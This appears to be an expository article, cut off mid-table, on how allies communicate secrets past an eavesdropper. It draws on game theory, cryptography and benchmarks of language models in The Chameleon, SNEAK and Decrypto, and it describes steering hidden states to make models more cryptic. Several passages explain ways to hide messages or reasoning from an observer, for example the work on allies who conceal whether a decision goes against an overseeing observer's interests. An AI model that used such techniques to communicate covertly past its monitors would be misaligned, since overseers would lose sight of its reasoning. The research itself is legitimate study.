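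The value depends heavily on whether players can talk privately. Suppose one of five players, picked at random, is an opponent. All five choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the majority wins only if all five choices match.

If the players can only talk publicly, the majority wins 1 time in 16, the same as if they couldn't talk at all. After they talk, the loyal players have no shared information that the opponent lacks. The opponent can pretend to be loyal, listen to everything, and choose whichever digit the others are less likely to agree on.

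With private channels, the majority wins 1 time in 6. Imagine a trusted mediator that picks at random from the 12 strings of five digits in which at most one digit differs from the rest. It privately tells each player one digit, and the loyal players choose the digit they were given. An opponent that receives a 0 sees six equally likely possibilities:

- The other four players all have 0.
- The other four all have 1.
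- One of the other four has 1 and the rest have 0, which can happen in four ways.

The majority has already lost in the last four cases. In the first two, the opponent has to guess whether to match its own digit or change it, and its guess can be right in only one of them.

The players can replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation. They split their inputs into shares, exchange the shares over private channels and calculate with them, so that each player learns only its own result. This works even against opponents with unlimited computing power, except for a tiny chance of failure, as long as the opponents make up less than half of the players. Carminati and colleagues use it to prove that the majority can get arbitrarily close to what it could achieve with a trusted mediator.

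The mediator also makes the best strategy easier to find. Loyal players can report what they know and follow the mediator's recommendations. Opponents may lie, but only by sending reports that a loyal player could have sent. If the opponents coordinate perfectly, this reduces the problem to a two-player zero-sum game, which a computer can solve in polynomial time for a fixed number of players. When all talk is public, finding the value is NP-hard. But if everyone has limited computing power, the players can use public-key encryption to exchange private messages over public channels.

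### The value of Avalon

Carminati and colleagues used this method to solve versions of the board game *Avalon*. Two of the five or six players are spies, and the loyal players win if three missions succeed. A spy on a mission can make it fail. In some versions, a loyal player called Merlin knows who the spies are, but the spies win if they identify Merlin at the end. Mordred is a spy whom Merlin can't identify. Percival is a loyal player who knows which two players are Merlin and a spy called Morgana, but not which is which.

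| Special roles | Three missions succeed (5 players) | Spies then identify Merlin (5 players) | Loyal players win (5 players) | Loyal players win (6 players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | – | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 66.9% | 38.7% | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 50.0% | 44.4% | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 90.5% | 38.3% | 55.8% | not solved |

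When Merlin is the only special role, the loyal players can use Merlin's knowledge without revealing who Merlin is. In the five-player game, the missions always succeed, and the spies can only guess at random which of the three loyal players is Merlin. If Mordred is also in the game, the team's choice of missions gives the spies some information about who Merlin is.

The version with two Mordreds is simple enough to work through by hand. Merlin can't see either spy, but the mediator still learns from the Merlin card that its holder is loyal. Without that information, the loyal players would win 30% × 2/3 = 20% of the time, because the spies can still guess Merlin. With five players, the team effectively has three attempts to send all three loyal players on a mission together. If Merlin is A, the mediator can try ABC, ABD and ABE.

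There are six possible loyal trios that include A, so one of the three attempts is right half the time. If the first succeeds, which has probability 1/6, the spies have a 1/3 chance of picking Merlin. If a later one succeeds, which has probability 1/3, they know that Merlin is A or B, because only those two went on every mission. The loyal players therefore win with probability

1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18, or 27.8%.

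Knowing that one player is loyal makes the missions more likely to succeed, but using that knowledge helps the spies find Merlin.

Even a trivial difference between loyal players can matter. Suppose two loyal players and one opponent vote for a winner, and the winner's team gets the prize. If the loyal players have identical role cards, they can win at most two-thirds of the time. If one card is marked A and the other B, they can always win by reading their cards aloud. The opponent can copy only one letter, so whoever announces the other must be loyal. The cards give the loyal players correlated private knowledge, which helps them even though all their talk is public.

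### When the sender might lie

If the sender's and the ally's interests differ at all, the ally also has to judge whether the sender is telling the truth. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that when nobody can verify a message and sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff, a second listener can make the message more credible or destroy its credibility.

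Suppose a cache is north or south, and each listener goes to the site it thinks is more likely. The table shows the sender's payoff when all the listeners go to the correct site. If they go to the wrong site, the sender gets 0.

| Who is listening | Cache north | Cache south | Is the truth credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | +3 | +3 | Yes |
| Mild eavesdropper | −1 | −1 | No |
| Ally and mild eavesdropper | +2 | +2 | Yes |
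| Dangerous eavesdropper | −4 | −1 | No |
| Ally and dangerous eavesdropper | −1 | +2 | No |

An honest message is credible only if the sender has no reason to lie in either state, so neither number can be negative. The mild eavesdropper wouldn't believe the sender in private, but it can believe a public message because the sender wouldn't want to mislead the ally. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

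The dangerous eavesdropper has the opposite effect, called subversion. When the cache is north, the sender would rather send both listeners south and get 0 than tell the truth and get −1. It would therefore say "south" wherever the cache is, so even the ally, who could have believed the sender in private, has no reason to believe the message.

Two listeners can also make a message credible when neither would believe it alone. Suppose a firm wants its lenders to think profits are high and its union to think they are low. Compared with lying, honesty with the lenders is worth +3 to the firm when profits are high and −1 when they are low. Honesty with the union is worth −1 when profits are high and +3 when they are low. In private, the firm would therefore lie to the lenders when profits are low and to the union when they are high. A public message reaches both, so honesty is worth +2 in either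 case and the firm can be believed.

If a sender would be honest with each listener in private, it would also be honest with both in public, because its payoff from honesty is non-negative with each listener and so is the sum. This holds only for full honesty, and partial honesty may not carry over from private to public messages. With three possible states, for example, a sender may be able to tell a listener credibly whether the first state is true, but not which of the other two is true if the first is not. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, finds cases with three types of sender in which private messages can be informative but no public message is credible.

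Even a sender that listeners would believe may prefer to say nothing. In another example from Farrell and Gibbons, a manager knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each will stay if she thinks she has an even chance but leave if she learns the other has been chosen, so a manager who wants to keep both has a reason to stay silent.

Allies whose interests match completely can trust each other but may still need to hide the reasons for a decision. Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2025), in *Subversive Conversations*, consider an observer who reads everything two allies say and can object to their decision. They show how a back-and-forth conversation can let the allies reach their best decision without revealing whether it goes against the observer's interests.

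### If the opponent doesn't know the strategy

The min-max cost in the team game is a guarantee, so it still holds if the eavesdropper doesn't know the team's strategy. The team might do better in that case, for example if the eavesdropper doesn't know which signal means "left". The cost could also be lower if the eavesdropper had to commit to a strategy first. Who commits first makes no difference if the game has an equilibrium between the teams, but one may not exist when teammates have to randomise independently.

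In hidden-role games, it matters which side commits to a strategy first. If the opponents had to commit first, the loyal majority could choose a long random passphrase and all announce it at the start. The opponents wouldn't know it, so everyone's role would become public. Carminati and colleagues prove that, with private communication, the game would then have the same value as if the roles had never been hidden. This doesn't work when the opponents know the majority's strategy, because they then know the passphrase too.

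The sender in Farrell and Gibbons's model can't commit to anything, so the ally may stop believing it. Suppose the cache is north with probability 60% and the dangerous eavesdropper is listening. Without credible messages, both listeners always go north, and the sender's average payoff is −0.6. If the sender could commit to telling the truth, its average payoff would be 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2.

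The sender could do better still by committing to lie some of the time. Suppose it always says "south" when the cache is south, and says "south" slightly less than two-thirds of the time when the cache is north. That message is still more likely to be true than false, so both listeners follow it, and the sender's average payoff is almost 0.6. This works even though the listeners know exactly how often the sender lies, as long as they are sure it won't lie more often.

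## Recognising allies without revealing the secret

Before acting on what a speaker says, an agent may need to check that the speaker is an ally. If all the allies already know a secret, they can use it for this check. Suppose every member of a team knows where the cache is, but an impostor has joined their conversation and is trying to find out. Each member only has to show the others that it knows the location, without letting the impostor work it out.

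### Checking takes fewer bits than telling

In Shannon's theory, the receiver works out which message the sender has sent. In identification, a theory that Rudolf Ahlswede and Gunter Dueck founded, the receiver has one message in mind and checks only whether the sender has sent that one. *Identification Codes and Post-Shannon Communication* (Labidi, Nilesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which uses hashing. The sender picks a random number called a seed, uses it to compute a short hash of the message, and transmits the seed and the hash. The receiver hashes its own candidate with the same seed and compares the two hashes.

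Sending someone a secret million-bit file can take a million bits, but a 64-bit seed and a 64-bit hash are enough to check that they already have the same file. With a suitable hash function, two different files match less than once in 10¹⁵ tries. Over a noisy channel of capacity C, a sender can transmit any of about 2^(nC) messages in n symbols. If the receiver only needs to check whether the message is one they have in mind, the number of possible messages rises to about 2^(2^(nC)).

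Identification can also require little secrecy. Labidi and colleagues report that on a wiretap channel, secure identification can use the ally's full capacity as long as the secrecy capacity is above zero. The sender can transmit the long seed openly and protect only the short hash. If the secrecy capacity is zero, as in a shared chat, secure identification is impossible because the eavesdropper can run the same test as the ally. For example, an eavesdropper that knows the secret is one of 15 words can hash all 15 and see which one matches.

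Allies who share the secret still have an advantage in a shared chat, because the secret works as a key. The difficulty is that it is also what they want to hide, so every use of the key gives some of it away. Gustavus Simmons found the limits, which Lai, El Gamal and Poor (2008) restate in *Authentication over Noisy Channels*. If X is the secret and M is the message an ally uses to prove itself, then

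P(pass) ≥ 2^(−I(X;M)) and P(guess) ≥ 2^(−H(X|M)).

P(pass) is the chance that an impostor that has heard nothing can produce an acceptable message. P(guess) is the chance that an impostor that has heard M can guess the secret. (Simmons's second bound was for an attacker that replaces a message it has heard, but it also holds for guessing.)

To prove the first bound, let the impostor choose each message as often as allies use it overall. It passes whenever the message fits the secret, so

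P(pass) = Σ P(x)P(m) = E[P(x)P(m)/P(x,m)] ≥ 2^(E log₂[P(x)P(m)/P(x,m)]) = 2^(−I(X;M)),

where the sum covers every pair of secret and message that can occur together.

The two exponents add up to H(X), so the product of the two chances is at least 2^(−H(X)), or 1/15 for 15 equally likely words. Suppose an ally names 12 of the 15 words, including the right one. This leaks 0.32 bits. An impostor would pass the same test 80% of the time, and one that hears the ally's answer can guess the word with probability 1/12. Naming only three words cuts the chance of passing to 20% but raises the chance of guessing to 1/3. In both cases the product is exactly 1/15, the lowest possible.

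Noise can remove this tradeoff. If everyone hears perfectly, the larger of the two chances must be at least 1/√15, or about 26%. Lai and colleagues show that if the ally has a better channel than the adversary, the sender can transmit the key itself under a wiretap code, and both chances can then fall to about 1/15, or 7%.

### The Chameleon game

Karabag and colleagues study the tradeoff in a board game called *The Chameleon*, which has at least three players. In their version, a game with N players and K candidate words goes as follows:

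1. Everyone sees the K words. Chance picks one of them as the secret and one player as the impostor, or chameleon. The other players learn the secret word but not who the impostor is.
2. The players speak once each, in a random order. Each hears the earlier responses first.
3. Everyone votes at the same time on who the impostor is.
4. If the vote picks the impostor, it gets one guess at the secret word.

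The allies win only if they catch the impostor and it then guesses wrong. They agree on a strategy before the game. The impostor knows that strategy and chooses its best reply, as in a hidden-role equilibrium.

The allies can win some games without using the secret at all. If everyone stays silent and the allies always vote for the first player, they catch the impostor with probability 1/N, and it guesses wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. They therefore win with probability

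(K − 1)/(NK).

With four players, this is 23.3% for 15 words and about the same for 16. None of the six language models that Karabag and colleagues tested reached 23.3% against GPT-5.

### Hinting too little or too much

In a stationary strategy, an ally draws each response from a probability distribution that depends on the secret word but not on what the others have said. Karabag and colleagues call a strategy concealing if the distributions for any two words are nearly the same, meaning that the KL divergence between them is at most α. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a response, and it is zero when the distributions are identical.

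The impostor can hide by drawing its response from the average of the K distributions. Moving it to a different place in the order then barely changes what the allies hear, and changes any player's chance of getting the vote by at most

s = √((K − 1)α/K).

Let P be the allies' chance of catching the impostor. Each innocent player gets the vote with an average chance of at least P − s, and all N chances add up to 1. So P + (N − 1)(P − s) ≤ 1, which gives

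P ≤ 1/N + (N − 1)s/N.

As α approaches zero, this limit approaches 1/N. With four players, 15 words and α = 0.001, the allies catch the impostor at most 27.3% of the time. The allies' responses do hide the word well. Karabag and colleagues show that the impostor's chance of guessing the word from them is at most 1/K + ((K − 1)/K)√((N − 1)α), which is 11.8% here.

Clearly revealing strategies have the opposite problem. Suppose each ally names 8 of the 15 words, choosing at random but always including the secret. Each wrong word has a 1/2 chance of being in any one ally's list. After all N − 1 allies have spoken, the average number of wrong words that appear in every list is

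14/2^(N−1).

With 11 players, this is 0.014, so the impostor knows the word in at least 98.6% of games and the allies win at most 1.4%, however well they vote.

Karabag and colleagues prove the general result for strategies in which every pair of words produces clearly different distributions. The impostor compares the words two at a time. For each pair, it sorts the possible responses by which word makes them more likely, then checks which word better fits the proportions it has heard. Its chance of error falls exponentially as the number of players grows, and so does the allies' chance of winning. (For both concealing and revealing strategies, the published formulas are tighter than the proofs support, but the conclusions still hold.)

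### Ruling out a few words at a time

Allies who follow a stationary strategy keep leaking information even after the impostor has given itself away. Karabag and colleagues give a better strategy, in which each response depends on the earlier ones. This strategy is simplest when K = l(N + 1), where K is the number of words, N is the number of players and l is a whole number. For example, l is 3 when there are four players and 15 words.

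1. The first player names 12 words, chosen at random but including the secret. In effect, it rules out three wrong words.
2. Each later player rules out three more wrong words at random, leaving nine, then six, then three.
3. If a player rules out the secret word, or the wrong number of words, the allies know it is the impostor. Those who have yet to speak give a blank response, and all the allies vote for that player.
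4. If nobody makes a mistake, the allies vote for the first player.

To the impostor, all the remaining words are equally likely at every stage, so it can't tell which ones are safe to rule out.

Here is one round. The words are the letters A to O, the secret is G, and the third player is the impostor.

- The first player rules out A, B and C.
- The second rules out H, K and M, which leaves D, E, F, G, I, J, L, N and O.
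- The impostor has to rule out three of these nine, and has a 1/3 chance of including the secret. It picks D, G and N.
- The fourth player sees that G has gone and gives a blank response.

The allies all vote for the third player. The impostor now knows that its mistake was D, G or N, so it guesses right with probability 1/3. If it had ruled out D, E and N instead, the fourth player would have continued as normal, the allies would have voted for the first player, and the impostor would have won.

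The allies' chances depend on when the impostor speaks:

| Impostor's turn | Chance that the allies catch it | Chance that the allies win |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2/3 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Third | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The allies always catch an impostor that speaks first, because they vote for the first player unless someone else makes a mistake. Whenever they catch the impostor, it has three words to choose from, so they win two-thirds of the time. The average of the last column is 34.7%. In general, the allies win with probability

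(1/N)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)(l − 1)/l.

Karabag and colleagues state a slightly lower guarantee, (ln(N + 1) + 0.4)/N × (l − 1)/l, which is 33.5% here. When l is large, the strategy wins more often than staying silent would, by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of N.

### What the guarantee depends on

The strategy works only if the allies have agreed on it in advance, and the original game has no stage for making that agreement. Even perfectly rational players might choose different strategies that are equally good. Karabag and colleagues suggest that copies of one language model come close to having an agreement because they have the same knowledge and reason in the same way.

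The allies also need a suitable vocabulary. In the model, a response can name any subset of the words, so 15 words allow 32,768 possible responses. An ordinary word rarely picks out exactly 12 of 15 candidates in a way that every ally will understand. But the allies can agree beforehand to divide the 15 words into five groups of three and have each player rule out one group. They then need only five code words and a blank, and their chance of winning is the same.

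Karabag and colleagues leave out the discussion that comes before the vote in the original game. Allies could use a discussion to question a suspicious player, but the secret contains only 3.9 bits, and each informative answer would reveal more of it.

Nobody knows the best result the allies could achieve. The upper limits for concealing and revealing strategies apply only to stationary ones, and a small change improves the strategy that rules out words. The first player gains nothing by speaking, since the allies will vote for it anyway if nobody else makes a mistake. Suppose there are 16 words in four groups of four. The first player stays silent, and each of the other three rules out one group. The allies then win with probability

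¼ × (3/4 + 3/16 + 1/4 + 3/8) = 39.1%,

compared with 23.4% for silence.

No strategy lets the allies win more than 15/16 of these games, because the impostor can pick a word at random, behave like an ally who knows that word, and guess it if caught. The impostor wins whenever it has picked the right word, which happens one time in 16. The allies' best possible win rate with four players and 16 words is therefore between 39% and 94%.

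The allies do much better when the secret has more possible values. Suppose it is a random six-digit number. The first player stays silent, and the next three state the first, second and third digits. An impostor that has to state a digit gets it wrong 90% of the time, and one that hears all three digits still has 1,000 numbers to choose from. The allies win about 92% of games. They can tolerate leaking 3.3 bits per digit because the secret has almost 20 bits.

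### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Cryptography lets two parties check that they know the same word while revealing almost nothing else, even if the list of candidates is short. In *Comparing Information Without Leaking It*, Fagin, Naor and Winkler (1996) consider two people who want to know whether they have the same information, and to learn nothing more if they don't. Outsiders should learn nothing, and neither person should gain by cheating. Fagin and his colleagues judged the cryptographic solutions satisfactory in every respect except simplicity.

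A zero-knowledge proof convinces a listener that a claim is true without conveying anything else. Its formal definition also uses the imitation argument. If the listener could have produced an equally convincing transcript alone, it can't have learned anything more from the transcript. *Private Handshakes* (2008) uses similar reasoning for two agents who want to test whether they belong to the same group. One member could fabricate a valid exchange with another, so a record of the exchange doesn't prove that the other took part.

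The handshake is a version of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange in which the base is secret. With a small prime, 23, it works like this:

1. A public rule turns each candidate word into a different base from the list 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16, 18. The secret word gives 3.
2. One player privately picks the exponent 4 and broadcasts 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23.
3. The other picks 5 and broadcasts 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13.
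4. The first player computes 13⁴ and the second computes 12⁵. Both leave 18, which is their key.
5. They exchange hashes that show they have the same key.

Suppose the second player is an impostor that guesses the base is 2. It picks the exponent 5 and broadcasts 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. The first player then computes 9⁴, which leaves a remainder of 6, while the impostor computes 12⁵, which leaves 18. The keys don't match, so the impostor fails the test and learns only that its guess was wrong.

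An eavesdropper learns nothing about the word from the broadcast numbers, even with unlimited computing power. Every number on the list is a power of every other, so whichever one is the base, a random exponent from 1 to 10 makes all ten possible broadcasts equally likely. The hashes in the last step are less secure, because an eavesdropper could take each candidate base, find the exponent that gives 12, compute the key and compare its hash with those sent. With a large enough prime, finding the exponents should take too long.

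This is a form of password-authenticated key exchange, which Hao and van Oorschot (2022) review in *SoK*. In a secure protocol of this type, an eavesdropper can't test guesses at the secret offline, and an impostor who takes part can test only one guess per run. *Authentication and Key Management Automation in Decentralized Secure Email and Messaging* (2020) uses the method to let people check each other's public keys with a short shared secret.

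If the rules of *The Chameleon* allowed such tests, the allies could win most games. Each pair of players would run a test, and the allies would vote for the player whose word didn't match theirs. In a game with four players and 15 words, the impostor could try a different word with each of the three allies and a fourth in its final guess, so the allies would win 11/15 of games, or 73%. The tests would have to include the players' names in the key calculation, or the impostor could relay messages between two allies and convince both that it knew the word.

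If each pair of players also had a private channel, they could use secure multi-party computation, as in hidden-role games. Each player would enter a word, and the computation would identify the word that differed from the rest. The impostor could guess once when entering a word and again after the vote, so the allies would win 13/15 of games, or about 87%.

Password-authenticated key exchange has several requirements of its own:

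- **A hard mathematical problem.** Nearly all practical designs rely on the same problem as Diffie and Hellman's exchange, so they are equally vulnerable to quantum computers.
- **Sound components.** Security proofs often treat a hash function or cipher as perfectly random, or assume that nobody knows a hidden relation between certain public numbers. Hao and van Oorschot report that researchers found security problems in nearly all the protocols selected in the first major standardisation effort, which ended in 2008.
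- **A limit on attempts.** An impostor that can run the test 15 times can try all 15 words.
- **A channel that carries large numbers.** Each pair has to exchange at least two or three messages full of random-looking digits. A player who may say only one ordinary word can't do this, so it has to reveal part of the secret to prove that it knows it.

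## What AI agents do in experiments

Language models that play *The Chameleon* usually give the secret away with their first clue. Karabag and colleagues ran games with 16 words and four players, three of them allied copies of one model. They ran 100 games for each pairing and discarded those in which a model's reasoning was too long, which left 84 for GPT-5. The table shows the results when the impostor was a fourth copy of the same model. The last row gives the odds if all four players give uninformative clues and vote at random.

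| Model | Allies catch the impostor | Caught impostor guesses the word | Allies win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Silence | 25% | 6% | 23% |

GPT-5 was good at spotting the impostor, but every impostor it caught then guessed the word correctly. A team with a 23% chance of winning each game would lose 84 in a row less than once in a billion tries. Qwen3 allies won most often, mainly because they faced a Qwen3 impostor, which is poor at guessing the word. Against a GPT-5 impostor, they won only 2% of games.

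In a separate test, GPT-4.1 tried to guess the word from only some of the clues that GPT-4.1 allies had given. It was right about 85% of the time with the first clue alone and about 95% with all three. An 85% success rate means that at most 0.23 of the word's original 4 bits of min-entropy remain. Later clues were vaguer, and the guesser did much worse when it saw the third ally's clue instead of the first. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models give vaguer clues in response to earlier ones that were too obvious, but by then the first clue has usually revealed the word.

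The agents did worse with more players, as the theory predicts for revealing strategies. Llama's allies won 14% of games with three players and 3% with eight. Staying silent would have given win rates of 31% and 12%, respectively.

Some of this shortfall comes from the task, because the models had no chance to agree on the code needed for the previous section's best strategy, which wins 39% of these games. Even giving clues that reveal nothing takes some coordination, since the prompt asked for a word related to the secret, and an ally who gives a vague clue when the others expect a specific one will attract votes. But these difficulties don't explain clues as specific as "Whopper", which Llama gave for Burger King in a list of 16 fast-food chains. A word such as "fries" would have followed the instructions and left many more chains possible.

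These models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort.

### Secrets that come out in discussion

Stronger models can keep a secret out of their clues but then reveal it while explaining their suspicions. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on 22 games, including a five-player version of *The Chameleon* with a round of discussion before the vote. Five of the ten models sometimes gave the secret word as their clue. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game.

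GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never made that mistake. But the GPT-5-mini allies named the word during the discussion in 70% of games, and the GPT-4o allies did so in 96%, out of about 27 games each. In one game, after the GPT-5-mini allies had given four reasonable hints at "rugby", one of them argued that "the clues scrum, tackle, ruck and lineout all point to rugby".

Caught impostors guessed the word in 63% of games where an ally had named it in discussion and in 15% of games where nobody had. This gap may overstate the effect of naming the word, because the clues may also have been easier in the games where it came up. Allies may have named the word partly because the prompt listed the impostor among the people in the discussion but included no warning that the impostor would read what they wrote.

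When one model played every seat, the allies won between 0% and 10% of games. They won none of the 30 games played by GPT-5-mini and none of the 30 played by GPT-4o. If everyone says nothing useful and votes at random, the allies win about 19% of games with five players and 16 words. The result from Karabag and colleagues therefore holds with different word lists and prompts, and mostly different models.

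Some models also reveal secrets to the adversary in *Spyfall*, a game where everyone except a spy knows a location. Six of the ten models tested named the location aloud in 19% to 82% of their games.

Telling agents not to talk isn't a general solution. In *Werewolves*, villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves, and one villager, the Seer, privately learns other players' roles. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it. When He et al. replaced the discussion with private reasoning that no other player could read, the villagers won only 22% of games, so the benefit comes from what the players tell each other. Most villagers have no secret to protect, and the Seer's knowledge helps little unless the others hear it.

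### Scoring a single message

Win rates combine the quality of the clues with the skill of the voters and the guesser. SNEAK, the benchmark by Avsian and Heck from March 2026, scores one message at a time. A model sees a category, usually with 12 words, and one secret word from the list. It writes a message of up to five words. Other language models then play the two listeners:

1. The ally knows the secret. It sees the message among five decoys, which a program generated without using the secret, and has to pick the one whose author knew the secret.
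2. The eavesdropper sees only the category, the word list and the message, and has to pick the secret.

Let p be the probability that the ally gives to the right message, and r the probability that the eavesdropper gives to the right word. With six messages and 12 words,

utility = (p − 1/6)/(1 − 1/6) and leakage = (r − 1/12)/(1 − 1/12),

where negative values count as zero. Both are 0 for a listener that guesses at random and 1 for one that is certain and correct. The combined score is utility × (1 − leakage). If p is 90% and r is 40%, utility is 0.88, leakage is 0.35 and the score is 0.58. Avsian and Heck multiply all three by 100 and average them over 1,394 secrets.

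| Who wrote the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95 | 67 | 29 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| A synonym for the secret | 76 | 71 | 12 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from their two companies, scored lower than a baseline that sends a generic word fitting the whole category. A typical bad message is "fetch" for a dog in a list of animals, which reveals the answer to the eavesdropper. A good one is "rabbit" for a hat in a list of clothes. An ally thinking of hats will remember the magician's trick, but few people who see "rabbit" will think of a hat.

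A strategy of either revealing or concealing the secret scores zero on this measure, because each message has either full leakage or no utility. A sender that named the secret half the time and said nothing the other half would average 50 on both utility and leakage but still score zero. To score higher, a sender needs to find a message that is useful without leaking everything.

In SNEAK, the ally already knows the secret, so the benchmark measures how well a sender can prove that it knows the secret too, as in *The Chameleon*, and not how well it can inform an ally. The imitation argument sets no limit here, because the ally has side information that the eavesdropper lacks. If the sender and the ally could agree on a password beforehand, they could score 100 by using it whatever the secret was. The decoys would never contain the password, because they don't come from an impostor trying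 to imitate the sender. No one knows what a sender can achieve without such an agreement, so the human score is the only evidence that much better results are possible.

The comparison with humans is unfair in two ways. Avsian and Heck collected three human answers for each of 117 secrets and counted only the best-scoring one, while each model had a single attempt. They also told the models that the message "should strongly hint at the secret word" and to think about what uniquely characterises it, but advised the human participants to avoid the most distinctive feature if it would make the secret easy to guess. Some of the models' leakage may therefore come from following their instructions.

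The comparison with the category synonym is also fragile. When Avsian and Heck used a language model to write new decoys, the synonym's score fell from 28 to 14, below GPT-5.4's 21. GPT-5.4's leakage was 69 in that test, compared with 50 in the main one. The eavesdropper never sees the decoys, so the new decoys can't have caused the change in leakage. The two tests must have used different messages or processed them differently.

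The simulated listeners are reliable enough to rank the models by leakage, but not to measure how much a capable eavesdropper would learn. The three listeners, Mixtral-8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, put the models in nearly the same order but differ on the amount of leakage. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's messages have a leakage of 57 with Mixtral as the listener and 77 with Llama. Human eavesdroppers picked the right word 45% of the time individually, and the most popular answer among five of them was right 68% of the time. The simulated listeners agreed with that answer on two-thirds of the messages. All three are older and weaker than the best models in the test, so a current model would probably infer more.

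### Getting models to say less

Telling a model to be cryptic has less effect than changing its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Karabag and colleagues told Llama and Qwen3 to aim for a level of openness from 1 (cryptic) to 10 (highly revealing). As the level rose, the models' hidden states shifted steadily in one direction.

They then dropped the instruction and steered the models:

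1. They recorded the hidden states in one middle layer while the model followed an instruction to play at level 3, and again at level 9.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to get the direction that separates concealing from revealing.
3. During play, they pushed the hidden states toward concealment while the model chose its clue.

Steering Llama took a strength of 16, although a strength of 6 covers the whole range that instructions can produce. After steering, its clues for Burger King changed from "Whopper", "bun" and "patty" to "sandwich", "fries" and "vessel".

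| Allies | Catch the impostor | Caught impostor guesses the word | Allies win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| – told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| – steered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| – told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| – steered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

Steering halved the ability of Llama's allies to recognise the impostor. They caught it less often than random voting would, which cancelled most of their gain in secrecy. Qwen3's allies remained as able to catch the impostor, and their win rate came closest to the 23% that staying silent would give. With about 100 games in each row, the 5- and 7-point rises in win rate could be due to chance, but the fall in the Llama impostor's guesses is too large for that.

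Much of the added secrecy depended on a weak opponent. When the allies caught a GPT-5 impostor, it guessed the word 63% of the time against steered Llama and 88% of the time against steered Qwen3. The allies won only 7% and 3% of their games against GPT-5. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so Karabag and colleagues could not try it on GPT-5.

Avsian and Heck tried a method that can be used with any model, in which the sender writes a hint and then a second hint based on the first. This cut Gemma's leakage from 59 to 26 and its utility from 92 to 63. Its score rose from 35 to 41, the highest of any model. The method did little for GPT-5.4, which scored only 23.

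He et al. had GPT-5-mini play ten games of *Spyfall* against itself, read the transcripts and write a strategy guide of more than a thousand words. The players who knew the location won 67% of games both with and without the guide. In *Werewolves*, the same method raised the werewolves' win rate from 37% to 67%.

### Hiding a code that changes every round

In *The Chameleon* and SNEAK, the allies share the secret from the start. In the board game *Decrypto*, the sender has to tell its ally something new in each round. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, turned the game into a test for language models. The sender and the ally share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane, which the eavesdropper doesn't know. A round works like this:

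1. The sender draws a code of three different digits from 1 to 4, say 2-3-4.
2. It gives one public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. The ally and the eavesdropper each guess the code.
4. Everyone sees the code and both guesses.

The sender and the ally lose if the ally gets two codes wrong or the eavesdropper gets two right. They win if they survive eight rounds.

The keywords are a secret key that the allies reuse, and the eavesdropper has causal disclosure. In the first round, it can only guess at random among 24 codes. It then learns that "Zeus" pointed to keyword 3, so if a later hint is "lightning", it can guess that this also means 3. The sender has to find hints that fit the keyword but don't resemble the earlier ones.

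An eavesdropper that learned nothing and guessed at random among the unused codes would still get two right in about 6% of games, so perfect partners could win at most about 94%. Shannon's bound doesn't rule out that rate. Lupu and colleagues draw the four keywords from a list of 680, which gives the set 37.6 bits of entropy, more than the 34.8 bits in eight codes. If the partners could agree on a cipher, they could use the keywords as a one-time pad with almost no leakage. The rules forbid this because each hint must relate to the meaning of its keyword. Nobody has worked out the best possible result under that restriction.

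Lupu and colleagues built simple sender and ally programs that did better than the language models. The programs use tables of word similarity, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. The sender picks a hint at random from the K nouns closest to the keyword, and the ally matches each hint to the keyword it is closest to. With K set to 16, teams of these programs did better than every team of language models in the main tests. The models tested included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and their teams seldom survived eight rounds.

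The programs succeed partly because they associate words in the same way. A larger K makes hints harder to intercept, and an ally with the same table can still follow them. But if the ally has a different table and K is above 128, most games end in misunderstanding. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest noun to "fire" in one table but isn't among the closest thousand in the other.

Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which pairs of humans played against Llama 3.1 70B. The humans won four. The researchers then replayed the games with a model in place of the eavesdropper or the ally, keeping the original hints.

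| Player substituted | Codes intercepted, as eavesdropper | Human pairs win | Codes misunderstood, as ally | Human and substitute win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-similarity program (GloVe) | 9 | 20% | 20 | 0% |
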